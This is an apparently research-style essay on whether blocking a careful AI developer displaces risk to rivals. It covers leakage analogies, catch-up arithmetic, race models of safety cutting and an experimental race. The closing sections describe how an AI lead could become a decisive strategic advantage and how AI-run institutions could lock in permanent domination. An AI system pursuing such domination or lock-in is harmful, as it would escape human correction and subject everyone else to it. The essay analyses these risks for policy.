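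A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so a climate policy still does some good at any leakage rate below 100 percent. A guardian's block can increase the total danger at a lower rate, because the rival's project is more dangerous than the one it replaces. If the rival's project is $k$ times as dangerous, this happens once the displacement rate $D$ exceeds $1/k$. With the AI developer's risk at 3 percent and its competitor's at 6 percent, the limit is 50 percent. With risks of 1 percent and 4 percent, it is 25 percent, the same as in the earlier calculation for a guardian that counts only disasters.

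### What carbon prices do to emissions elsewhere

Estimates of leakage vary widely. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on schemes that require companies to hold a permit for every tonne they emit. Twenty-five of the studies predicted leakage with economic models, most of which simulate a whole economy. Their estimates ranged from −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. A negative rate means emissions elsewhere also fell, for example because cleaner technology spread.

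Studies of what companies actually did found much less movement of trade. Chen and colleagues pooled three of them and found no statistically significant effect. Most of this research covers the early years of the European scheme, when governments gave vulnerable industries many free permits, so companies had little reason to move. These low figures are a poor guide to the effect of a guardian's veto, because a veto is far harsher than a carbon price.

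Investment moved more readily. China's pilot carbon schemes charged only about $5 a tonne on average, yet companies invested in regions outside them, and some shifted emissions to sister companies that the rules didn't cover. But in the Japanese schemes of Tokyo and Saitama, companies cut emissions even at their unregulated sites. If AI developers behave like the Chinese companies, a short hold may displace little activity, while a veto they expect to last may lead them to build their next data centre elsewhere.

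*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated leakage from trade between 49 countries in 14 manufacturing sectors from 2000 to 2020. The median rate was about 3 percent, but the average was 14 percent, because a few combinations of country and sector leaked heavily. Small open economies and basic metals had especially high rates.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI projects moved at these rates and that the rival's projects were four times as dangerous. For every 100 units of danger that a block removed, rivals would add 12 at the median rate of 3 percent, 56 at the average of 14 percent, and 108 at the modelled mean of 27 percent. The block would increase total danger only at the 27 percent rate, and then only slightly. But a guardian would care about particular projects, and a few of those might have leakage rates as high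 as those of basic metals.

Leakage also depends on who takes part. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10 percent of the world's emissions lowered the leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. One study they cite calculated that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 to 3 percent if China joined the European Union's efforts. A guardian might likewise gain more from bringing in one major rival than from signing up a dozen small states.

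Some carbon leakage happens without any factory moving. When regulated countries buy less coal and oil, the price falls and other countries burn more. Blocking an AI developer could have a similar effect. If the guardian stops a developer's training run, the cloud company can rent the idle machines to somebody else, and the developer's engineers may take jobs with a competitor. The guardian could prevent the rental by keeping the machines idle, but somebody would have to pay for them.

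### American limits on stem-cell research

Restrictions on research are a closer comparison than carbon prices. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. Many of them thought the new lines were more promising, and commentators feared that the United States would fall behind.

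Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on these cells. They compared American with foreign authors, then compared that difference with the one in RNA interference, a way of silencing genes discovered at about the same time. The policy didn't affect RNA interference research, so that field indicates how the American share might have changed without the policy.

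American output fell by about 59 percent relative to other countries in 2002 and 2003. It was 29 percent lower from 2004 to 2007, though by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Output had already begun to fall in 2001. Because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, the announcement in August that year can't explain much of this early decline. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged researchers. If so, a guardian could slow careful actors just by seeming likely to block them.

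The American share of research can fall without any research moving abroad, as it would if American scientists wrote 40 papers instead of 100 while foreign scientists kept writing 100. Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant change in stem-cell output as a whole relative to the comparison field. This figure appears to describe the other countries, although they call it worldwide, because their equation has a separate term for American output. If so, foreign output didn't clearly surge and the displacement rate between countries was low, though the estimate can't rule out a small increase in foreign output.

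Few countries changed their policies because of the American decision. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries did generally increase their support, hoping to gain an advantage, but they spent little compared with even the limited American funds. Their interest in the field could easily have grown even without the restriction.

More of the movement happened inside the United States. The restriction covered only federal money, and the researchers best able to find other money carried on. The top 25 universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions did not. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about 50 million dollars from donors by 2006. It kept this work physically separate from its federally funded research. American scientists also kept publishing joint papers with foreign colleagues after 2001, even as papers with only American authors declined.

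The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* goes further and argues that the policy increased funding worldwide by mobilising states, industry and philanthropists. That would mean a displacement rate above 100 percent, at least for money. But the timing suggests that the states did not have a large effect. New Jersey was the first to pay for research projects, in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. Private donors moved faster but still took several years to replace the withheld federal money.

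The case suggests that a guardian's partial block becomes less effective as applicants find ways around it. It is weaker evidence that blocking shifts work to less careful actors, because the universities that continued with private money were not obviously less careful than those that stopped.

### Harvard's cooling experiment

Harvard researchers planned to release reflective particles into a small part of the stratosphere in a project called SCoPEx. It would have been the world's first outdoor experiment of its kind, according to *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). The experiment never took place, which Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. The team told its advisory committee in August 2023 that it had suspended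 the work, and the Salata Institute's *An Update on SCoPEx* records that the lead researcher formally gave it up in March 2024.

In Temple (2024), *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner warned that responsible researchers who decide against geoengineering work leave "ample room for irresponsible actors".

Private companies have gone ahead. Make Sunsets, a small American company, releases balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is developing its own reflective particles and hopes to sell a cooling system to governments. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that Stardust has raised 75 million dollars. Its first outdoor experiments could have come as early as April 2026, according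 to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). The article also reports complaints that the company is moving too fast and reveals too little about its materials. Harvard's team, by contrast, had published its plans and submitted them to outside advisers.

But Stardust started in March 2023, five months before Harvard's team reported the suspension. The dates aren't conclusive, because SCoPEx had suffered setbacks for years and investors could already have expected it to fail. Even so, Stardust's business depends on governments wanting to cool the planet, and a small completed experiment at Harvard would hardly have made them want this less. A successful test might even have helped the company raise money. The displacement rate was therefore probably close to zero.

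The less careful actors' share of projects rose here because the careful actor left, which can be mistaken for displacement. If one careful and two careless projects are under way and the careful one stops, the careless share rises from two thirds to 100%, but there are still only two careless projects. The world loses the careful project's results and its example. Wagner credited Harvard's team with setting a standard for responsible research, and private companies have less reason to follow a standard nobody practises.

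### Biological weapons after 1969

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons and ordered the stockpile destroyed, though research on defences continued. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that helped expand its secret programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people.

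The United States, the careful actor, stopped, and the Soviet Union did the same work on a larger scale, with fatal carelessness and without effective inspection. This looks like the worst case for restraint, but the American decision did not create the Soviet programme, which dated from the 1920s. New methods for altering genes also gave the Soviet government a reason to expand it in the 1970s, whatever the United States did.

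Many Soviet officials apparently didn't believe the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues took Nixon's announcement for a trick. If they thought a secret American programme was still running, they weren't taking advantage of an American withdrawal. An open American programme would have given them at least as strong a reason to expand. One former official's recollection isn't proof of what the leadership thought, but it fits the secrecy and scale of the Soviet effort.

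The growth of a rival's programme after a restraint is weak evidence of displacement. A guardian would have to ask what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had continued. It might have built the same programme or a larger one. In that case, the American restraint had a displacement rate near or below zero, although it failed to stop the danger.

### How fast a rival could catch up in AI

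No comparable history exists for a long block on advanced AI, but simple arithmetic gives a first idea of how long one could last. Suppose a leading developer pauses while a rival with a tenth of its computing power continues. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as in the estimate that Carlsmith cites, the rival catches up after

$$T = 8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 27 \text{ months}$$

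The rival would then match the model the leader already had, but the guardian is blocking the leader's next model. If that model needs three times as much computing power, the rival has to make up a factor of thirty, which takes 39 months.

The rival may also buy more chips. If it doubles its computing power every year, the 27 months shrink to 16. The eight-month figure may also be out of date. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database of models with their estimated training computation and a combined score across many tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142.0. An updated version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 142.2 in May with about an eighth of the training computation. Under the eight-month rule, that reduction would have taken two years rather than three months.

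If better efficiency were the whole explanation, the computing power needed would have halved about once a month. The arithmetic is very sensitive to this figure:

| Computing power needed halves every | A rival with a tenth catches up in | A rival with a hundredth catches up in |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 7 months |

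The last row probably understates how long a pause could last. DeepSeek may have had efficient methods well before Anthropic released its model, so the three months may not measure how fast those methods improved. The computing figures are estimates, and developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. But a second pair of models shows a similar pattern. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated computation.

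A pause could also slow the rival. Followers learn from the leaders' publications, from people who change jobs and from the outputs of the leaders' released models, so a leader that stops training gives them less new work to copy. A broad pause would also stop many of the experiments that reveal efficient methods. If the rate of efficiency progress halved, the 27 months would become 53. A pause that binds only one company would slow progress much less, because every other laboratory would keep experimenting.

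### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI's measurements of open-weight models show how quickly followers catch up with leaders who keep advancing. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computers can run one. A guardian can't recall copies from private computers, so these models are largely beyond its reach.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from January to 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the 2026 lag was six months.

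Epoch AI thinks these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at public ones, and leading companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can make an open-weight model look worse than it is.

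The lag is longer for some dangerous abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

If a guardian holds back a careful developer's new model for a year, an open-weight model of similar ability will probably appear before the hold ends. That would defeat the purpose of the hold, but it wouldn't necessarily be displacement. Open-weight developers were four months behind when nobody was blocking the leaders, so most of them would probably have released the same models anyway. The displacement rate measures how much of the later activity the hold caused, whereas the lag only shows how long a hold can keep an ability out of circulation.

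Closed competitors may be much closer to the leader than open-weight models are. A company that trains similar models and keeps the weights secret could be only weeks behind the leader, or secretly ahead. Epoch AI can't score unreleased models.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026, and its longer hold on one large run, offer a small test. If OpenAI had stopped all work for those two weeks while a competitor kept to its usual pace, the competitor would have gained two weeks, about an eighth of the four-month lag of open-weight models. In fact, OpenAI continued other work.

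In mid-October, the best open-weight model was still at least six months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. This isn't enough evidence to measure displacement. The four-month gap from May is for general ability, so comparing it with the October gap doesn't show whether the gap grew or shrank during the pause.

A change in ranking among the leading closed developers would also be hard to interpret. A company that released a better model in September or October would have done most of the work before it knew that OpenAI would pause. The release would count as displacement only if the company had enlarged a training run, started it earlier or dropped a precaution because of the pause. OpenAI claims that a pause puts it at a disadvantage, but its position can worsen even if no competitor does anything differently.

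The pauses show that a leading company can briefly stop some of its work without losing its place to open-weight models, but they can't show what would happen during a veto or even a six-month hold. Competitors have little reason to change their plans for a two-week interruption, but they could order chips, hire staff and start new runs if they expected a leader to stay blocked for a year.

### What data would settle the rate

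Furman and colleagues write that, for a clean measurement, the restraint should come as a surprise, start on a clear date, and leave a similar field untouched. Blocks on AI training could meet the first two conditions, but a comparison field is harder to find because chips and researchers move easily between kinds of AI work.

Counting rivals' projects before and after one block would reveal very little. Suppose rivals normally start ten large training runs in a quarter, with random variation of about three either way. A guardian stops one run by a careful actor, and the true displacement rate is 50 percent. The block then causes half an extra run on average, which is too small an increase to distinguish from chance. Even if researchers knew the normal average exactly, they would need about 280 similar blocks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance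 level.

Evidence about individual decisions would be far more useful. Dated records of rivals' chip orders, budgets and intended start dates for each run, made before a block, would show which plans changed afterwards. Interviews and internal messages could show why, although a company has reason to say it would have gone ahead anyway. Inspectors could obtain such records from members of a treaty. For a hostile state, they would have to rely on satellite images, chip sales and spies, which may reveal a new data centre but rarely why it was built.

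A guardian could also use its own holds to measure displacement. For projects with little at stake, it could choose at random between holds of one and three months, then check whether rivals in the same field moved faster during the longer ones. Choosing at random would prevent the comparison from being skewed by longer holds on the most contested projects. The results might not apply to the most dangerous projects, where rivals have the strongest reasons to move and experimenting is riskiest.

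## Whether holding back one contestant makes a race more dangerous

The displacement rate counts the extra projects that rivals start but doesn't measure how carefully they run them. A block could leave the number of foreign training runs unchanged and still increase the danger if rivals saw a chance to win and cut testing from two months to two weeks. Or they could take more care because their strongest competitor had stopped. Nobody has observed either reaction to a guardian, so the evidence comes from mathematical models of races and one experiment.

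### Safety and the size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

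Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when $e$ is 0, but when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $D$. To overtake a leader with safety level $s$, the second team has to choose a level below $s - D$. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $(1-e)s$. Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk as long as

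$$s - D \le (1-e)\,s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s \le \frac{D}{e}$$

So the leader chooses a safety level of $D/e$, or complete safety if $D$ is larger than $e$. A higher level would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake. The leader uses its lead to be safer, much as in Carlsmith's idea of burning a lead.

More teams usually mean smaller gaps and therefore more danger. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.8, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

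| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 3 | 58% | 71% | 69% |
| 5 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

Teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell when skimping on safety would decide the race. Less enmity between teams also reduces the danger, whatever they know.

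### Stopping the leader

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss a guardian that stops one team, but their rule for the leader's safety can be applied to one. Take three teams with an enmity of 0.8 that know each other's capabilities, and suppose the guardian removes the most capable:

| Capabilities | Winner's safety without a block | Winner's safety if the guardian stops the leader |
|---|---|---|
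| 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 |
| 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |

In the first race, the block raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 87.5 percent because it leaves two closely matched teams competing. In the second, it cuts the risk from 87.5 to 25 percent because the new leader is far ahead of its only remaining rival.

All the teams in this model are equally scrupulous. The calculation with $h$ and $R$ treated the rival's carefulness as fixed, but here a rival with the same values as the blocked team can become less careful because of its position.

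If capabilities are distributed at random among three teams, the gap between the second and third teams is as likely to be large as the gap between the first and second. Stopping the leader therefore leaves the average risk at 69 percent. Stopping the second team cuts it to 38 percent, because the leader then has only the weakest team behind it. If the only goal were a safer race, a guardian would do better to hold back the second team, provided it could reach that team.

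A hold differs from a veto because the leader later rejoins the race. Suppose there are only two teams, with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.6, and the leader loses 0.1 relative to its rival for each month it is held. The winner's safety is 0.5 without a hold and 0.25 after a two-month hold. It falls to zero after four months, when the teams are level, so that is the worst time for a hold to end. After eight months the rival is ahead by 0.4, and safety is back at 0.5. Under a veto, the rival would have no competitor and, in the model, no reason to cut corners.

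The answer changes if the teams keep their capabilities secret. A team that knows only its own capability $c$ chooses a safety level of $c/(1 + e(n-1))$, up to a maximum of 1, where $n$ is the number of teams. More capable teams are therefore safer. If the guardian stops the leader without telling anyone, the second team wins with a lower safety level. The risk rises from 62 to 77 percent in the first race and from 62 to 65 percent in the second. Under these assumptions, a secret block on the leader can never make the race safer.

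### Luck and false impressions

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, so a tiny lead can decide everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-m(k_1-k_2))}$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if $m$ is 1, and 98 percent of the time if $m$ is 20. As $m$ grows without limit, the states' choices approach those in the earlier model.

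When luck matters a lot, neither state gains much by cutting corners, so both stay safe and stopping one of them changes little. The race usually becomes more dangerous as a lead becomes more likely to decide the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear research. When estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results openly. Once the estimates had narrowed, the American government spent heavily and pressed ahead despite some of its scientists' fears. On this reasoning, blocking a careful actor is most likely to affect rivals' safety late in a project, when everyone knows what it takes to finish.

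Knowing each other's capabilities puts rivals in more danger than secrecy does only when small leads are decisive. Otherwise openness helps, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A government whose developers are on hold might similarly overestimate what a foreign rival is doing.

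Emery-Xu and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate their model and didn't measure the risks, so the cases don't test it. They also consider races in which both the winner and the loser run dangerous tests. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state keeps the full benefit of its own speed while the other's caution reduces part of the risk. This is a reason to block the careful actor if the rival will run its tests anyway.

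### Laggards who gamble

A distant follower is harmless in the model with $D/e$, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that some followers are the most dangerous contestants. The draft paper models two states that gradually learn about a technology, and each can deploy it now or wait until it knows more. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both. A state with more knowledge can deploy an equally powerful version more safely.

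They compare the states to runners near the finish. Runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up. A runner who is a moderate distance behind can win only by cutting a corner.

Whether the laggard gambles depends on how much it hates to lose and how well its weaker technology works. If both are high, the race becomes safer when the laggard catches up. If either is lower, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when the two are level. The choice also depends on how dangerous the technology is. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, everyone deploys at full power if a single attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above that figure, the laggard can do better by waiting.

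If a contestant that has fallen behind becomes desperate and reckless, the leader may also become less careful and deploy earlier, to win before that rival causes a disaster.

The two models give different results for a hold that brings the contestants level. Armstrong and colleagues find this the most dangerous position, while Stafford and colleagues find it can be safer than leaving a capable and hostile laggard behind. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions only take time, so a close race leaves no time for them. Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge makes a technology safer, so a laggard that catches up also learns to avoid accidents. Both assumptions are partly true of AI, since developers need time for tests but also learn from experience how models fail.

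Stafford and colleagues suggest that third countries could reduce the danger by helping a desperate laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against applying this too generally, and think reducing enmity may work better. Rendall and colleagues give a possible example of a laggard gambling outside AI development. They think states that are losing ground might be tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

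### When contestants copy whoever wins

Real developers may imitate successful competitors instead of calculating the best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 players who race in pairs and tend to copy those who earn more. A safe player pays a cost in every round and advances at speed 1. An unsafe player avoids the cost and advances at a higher speed $s$, but may lose all its earnings in a setback. A third kind of player starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move.

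If the race is short and the final prize large, the players are better off when everyone is safe if the probability $p$ of a setback satisfies

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

But they learn to play safely only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

At a speed of 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though everyone would earn more by playing safely, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, players choose safety without regulation. Below 33 percent, regulation makes them worse off, because the speed they give up is worth more than the setbacks they avoid. In a very long race, the distant prize matters less, and safe players often do well without regulation. If the risk is low, the model even supports encouraging them to take more of it.

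"Worse off" refers only to the racers. Han and colleagues checked that their results still hold when racers share a setback, but they don't count deaths among bystanders. A guardian concerned with catastrophes should therefore not treat any risk below 33 percent as acceptable.

Their regulation also applies to everyone. If a guardian could stop only the safe player in a pair, the unsafe one would collect the whole prize, and others would copy it. This is an inference from the model, which has no such block, but it suggests that a partial block can spread unsafe play to other races.

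How far unsafe play spreads may depend on whom the guardian blocks. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled the same kind of players on networks. When everyone had four neighbours, the results hardly changed. When a few players had far more connections than the rest, unsafe play became much rarer, and they concluded that interventions on a well-chosen minority could influence the whole population. By the same reasoning, blocking a careful developer whom many others imitate could do more harm than blocking one whom few imitate.

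### An experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race for money. They recruited 471 participants online between June 2024 and July 2025. Most of those they excluded ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

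Each participant played the role of a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest by the end won another 100 points, worth £2, or 50 each if they tied.

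A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, two players who were always safe would earn 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would average about 61 points in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. But one unsafe round was enough to beat an opponent who always played safe, and even in the 90 percent group it carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback.

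The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time whether their group faced a maximum risk of 60 percent or 90 percent. Their taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

People in the 10 percent group were unsafe 64 percent of the time. This differed from each of the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, which was barely significant. One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference. The researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

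The claim in the title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. When both players had just chosen safely, each step that a participant was ahead lowered the log-odds of an unsafe choice by 0.296 (p = 0.048). At that rate, being one step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 percent. But the effect was not significant when the analysis excluded each participant's first move. After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimate changed direction, with participants who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again.

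One difficulty is that participants' own choices determined their positions in the race. Unsafe choices are faster, so reckless people tend to be ahead, and this could hide a real effect of falling behind. The experiment is weak evidence that people who fall behind take more risks.

The opponent's behaviour seemed to matter more. After an opponent's unsafe move, the log-odds of a player making an unsafe choice rose by 0.61, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preplanned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the effect was less than half as large and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

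The experiment also provides little evidence about catastrophes, because a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. Every participant had a competitor, so there is no comparison with people working alone, and no participant had to stop while their competitor continued.

### After the hold ends

None of these works studies a guardian, but they suggest that a careful actor may take more risks if a guardian holds it back and then releases it when it is behind. It may have been careful partly because it was ahead. A laboratory that planned three months of tests when nobody was close may settle for three weeks when it has to catch up. The model with gambling laggards predicts this if the laboratory still has a chance and badly wants to win. The experiment adds only a little support.

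The guardian has power over the laboratory, so it could respond to this by requiring the laboratory to pass the original tests before release, however far behind it has fallen. The laboratory would then have even less chance of winning and more reason to move its work abroad.

The other inference is more favourable to blocking. A rival left comfortably ahead may take more care, as the new leader does in the race with capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. For this to happen, the rival must know that it is ahead, care about the danger and expect its lead to last. If it thinks the hold will end in three months, it may hurry to finish before then, as in the preemption models. The guardian cannot make such a rival run any tests.

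Briefly holding back a leader with one close rival looks particularly risky, because the rival can catch up, leaving neither with a secure lead. A long block looks better if it leaves the rival far ahead of everyone else, but then the rival gets whatever advantage comes from finishing first.

### What would test the models

The models leave out much of what makes an actor careful. All the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have the same enmity and differ only in capability, although Armstrong and colleagues note that a refined model could vary enmity too. In reality, one developer may run tests because its staff insist on them, and another may skip them no matter how far ahead it is. Teams in these models also don't share safety research, so stopping one never deprives the others of its discoveries. The models assume that every team is racing, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is.

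Researchers could study real blocks to see whether the gaps between developers matter as much as they do in the models. After a guardian stopped a leader, they could record how long the next developer spent on safety tests, how many staff worked on them and whether it released AI models that had failed. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, the new leader should cut its tests when a third developer is close behind and extend them when nobody is. If developers follow fixed habits, their tests should stay the same in both cases.

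A laboratory experiment could be done sooner. Three players could race, with a computer assigning their starting positions at random and then making the leader sit out several rounds. Researchers could compare how the other two behave when they are close together and when they are far apart, and observe what the leader does after returning. Assigning positions at random would remove the main weakness of the 2026 experiment. The game would be relevant to catastrophes only if it also included a setback that wipes out everyone's earnings, including those of players who had been safe throughout.

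## How long a first mover's advantage lasts

If a guardian stops the careful actor and a rival wins the race, the rival still has to keep what it has won. The displacement objection is strongest if the rival's lead is permanent, but that is a much stronger claim than that the rival gets ahead. A rival with a temporary lead only has better technology for a while. A rival with a decisive advantage could use that technology to dominate everyone else. Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a superiority large enough for "complete world domination". Lock-in means that the order the winner sets up survives every later attempt to change it.

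A country that is ahead may be unable to dominate others, may choose not to, or may dominate for decades and then fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's lead has a 40 percent chance of becoming decisive, that a rival with a decisive lead has a 50 percent chance of dominating others, and that its rule would become permanent in half of those cases. The chance of lock-in is then 10 percent. In the earlier example, certain lock-in halved the guardian's threshold from 14 to 7 percent. A 10 percent chance lowers it only to about 13 percent.

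### How a lead could become decisive

The usual argument starts with AI that does AI research. If a developer's AI can improve the next version of itself, the developer moves faster than its competitors, and the better version speeds up the developer's work again. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

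When AI progresses faster, a follower that stays the same number of months behind is further behind in ability. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trail the leaders by four months, or about 8 points on its Capabilities Index, a combined test score. At ten times the pace, four months would amount to about 80 points, five times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026.

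In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a leading project's advantage depends largely on how long the jump from human-level to far superhuman AI takes. Competing projects in earlier technologies were usually a few months to a few years apart. If the jump takes days or weeks, one project will probably finish it before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time.

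Economic growth could widen a gap in a similar way. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers what happens if AI and robots do most of the work, so that a larger economy can build more of both and grow faster still. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. But suppose the growth rate itself rises with output $Y$:

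$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - aY_0t}$$

With $a$ at 0.1 a year and starting outputs of 1.1 and 1, the leader's economy is 10 percent larger than the follower's at first, 83 percent larger after eight years and eleven times as large after nine. The follower is 11 months behind throughout. The equation soon predicts infinite output, so it can only describe a short period. It also assumes that neither technology nor machines cross the border. A follower that can buy the leader's robots or copy its methods would grow faster than the equation predicts.

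A huge economy isn't enough to defeat a country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to fear them. To get a monopoly, a state might have to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or build defences that stop an entire retaliatory attack. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the main reason to doubt that a state could do this, which is that governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attack that disabled most of an arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads ready for launch.

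No single model is likely to give its developer dominance either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of the capability gap between developers may matter more, and that a developer at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one just behind it.

### What could make domination permanent

Past dictatorships and empires ended partly because rulers died, heirs disagreed and soldiers refused orders. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove these causes of change. An institution of the kind they describe might work like this:

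1. Its founders record their goals in detail, perhaps as AI systems that understand them, and store many digital copies.
2. Error-correcting software compares the copies and repairs any that have changed.
3. AI systems run the institution, including its army and police.
4. Preserved copies check whether newer systems still pursue the original goals, and the institution resets or replaces any that don't.

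Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years or much longer, as long as no outside power could defeat it. William MacAskill makes a related case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also for Forethought. He argues that AI-run institutions, or rulers who no longer die of old age, could preserve the effects of present choices, which many people expect to fade over time.

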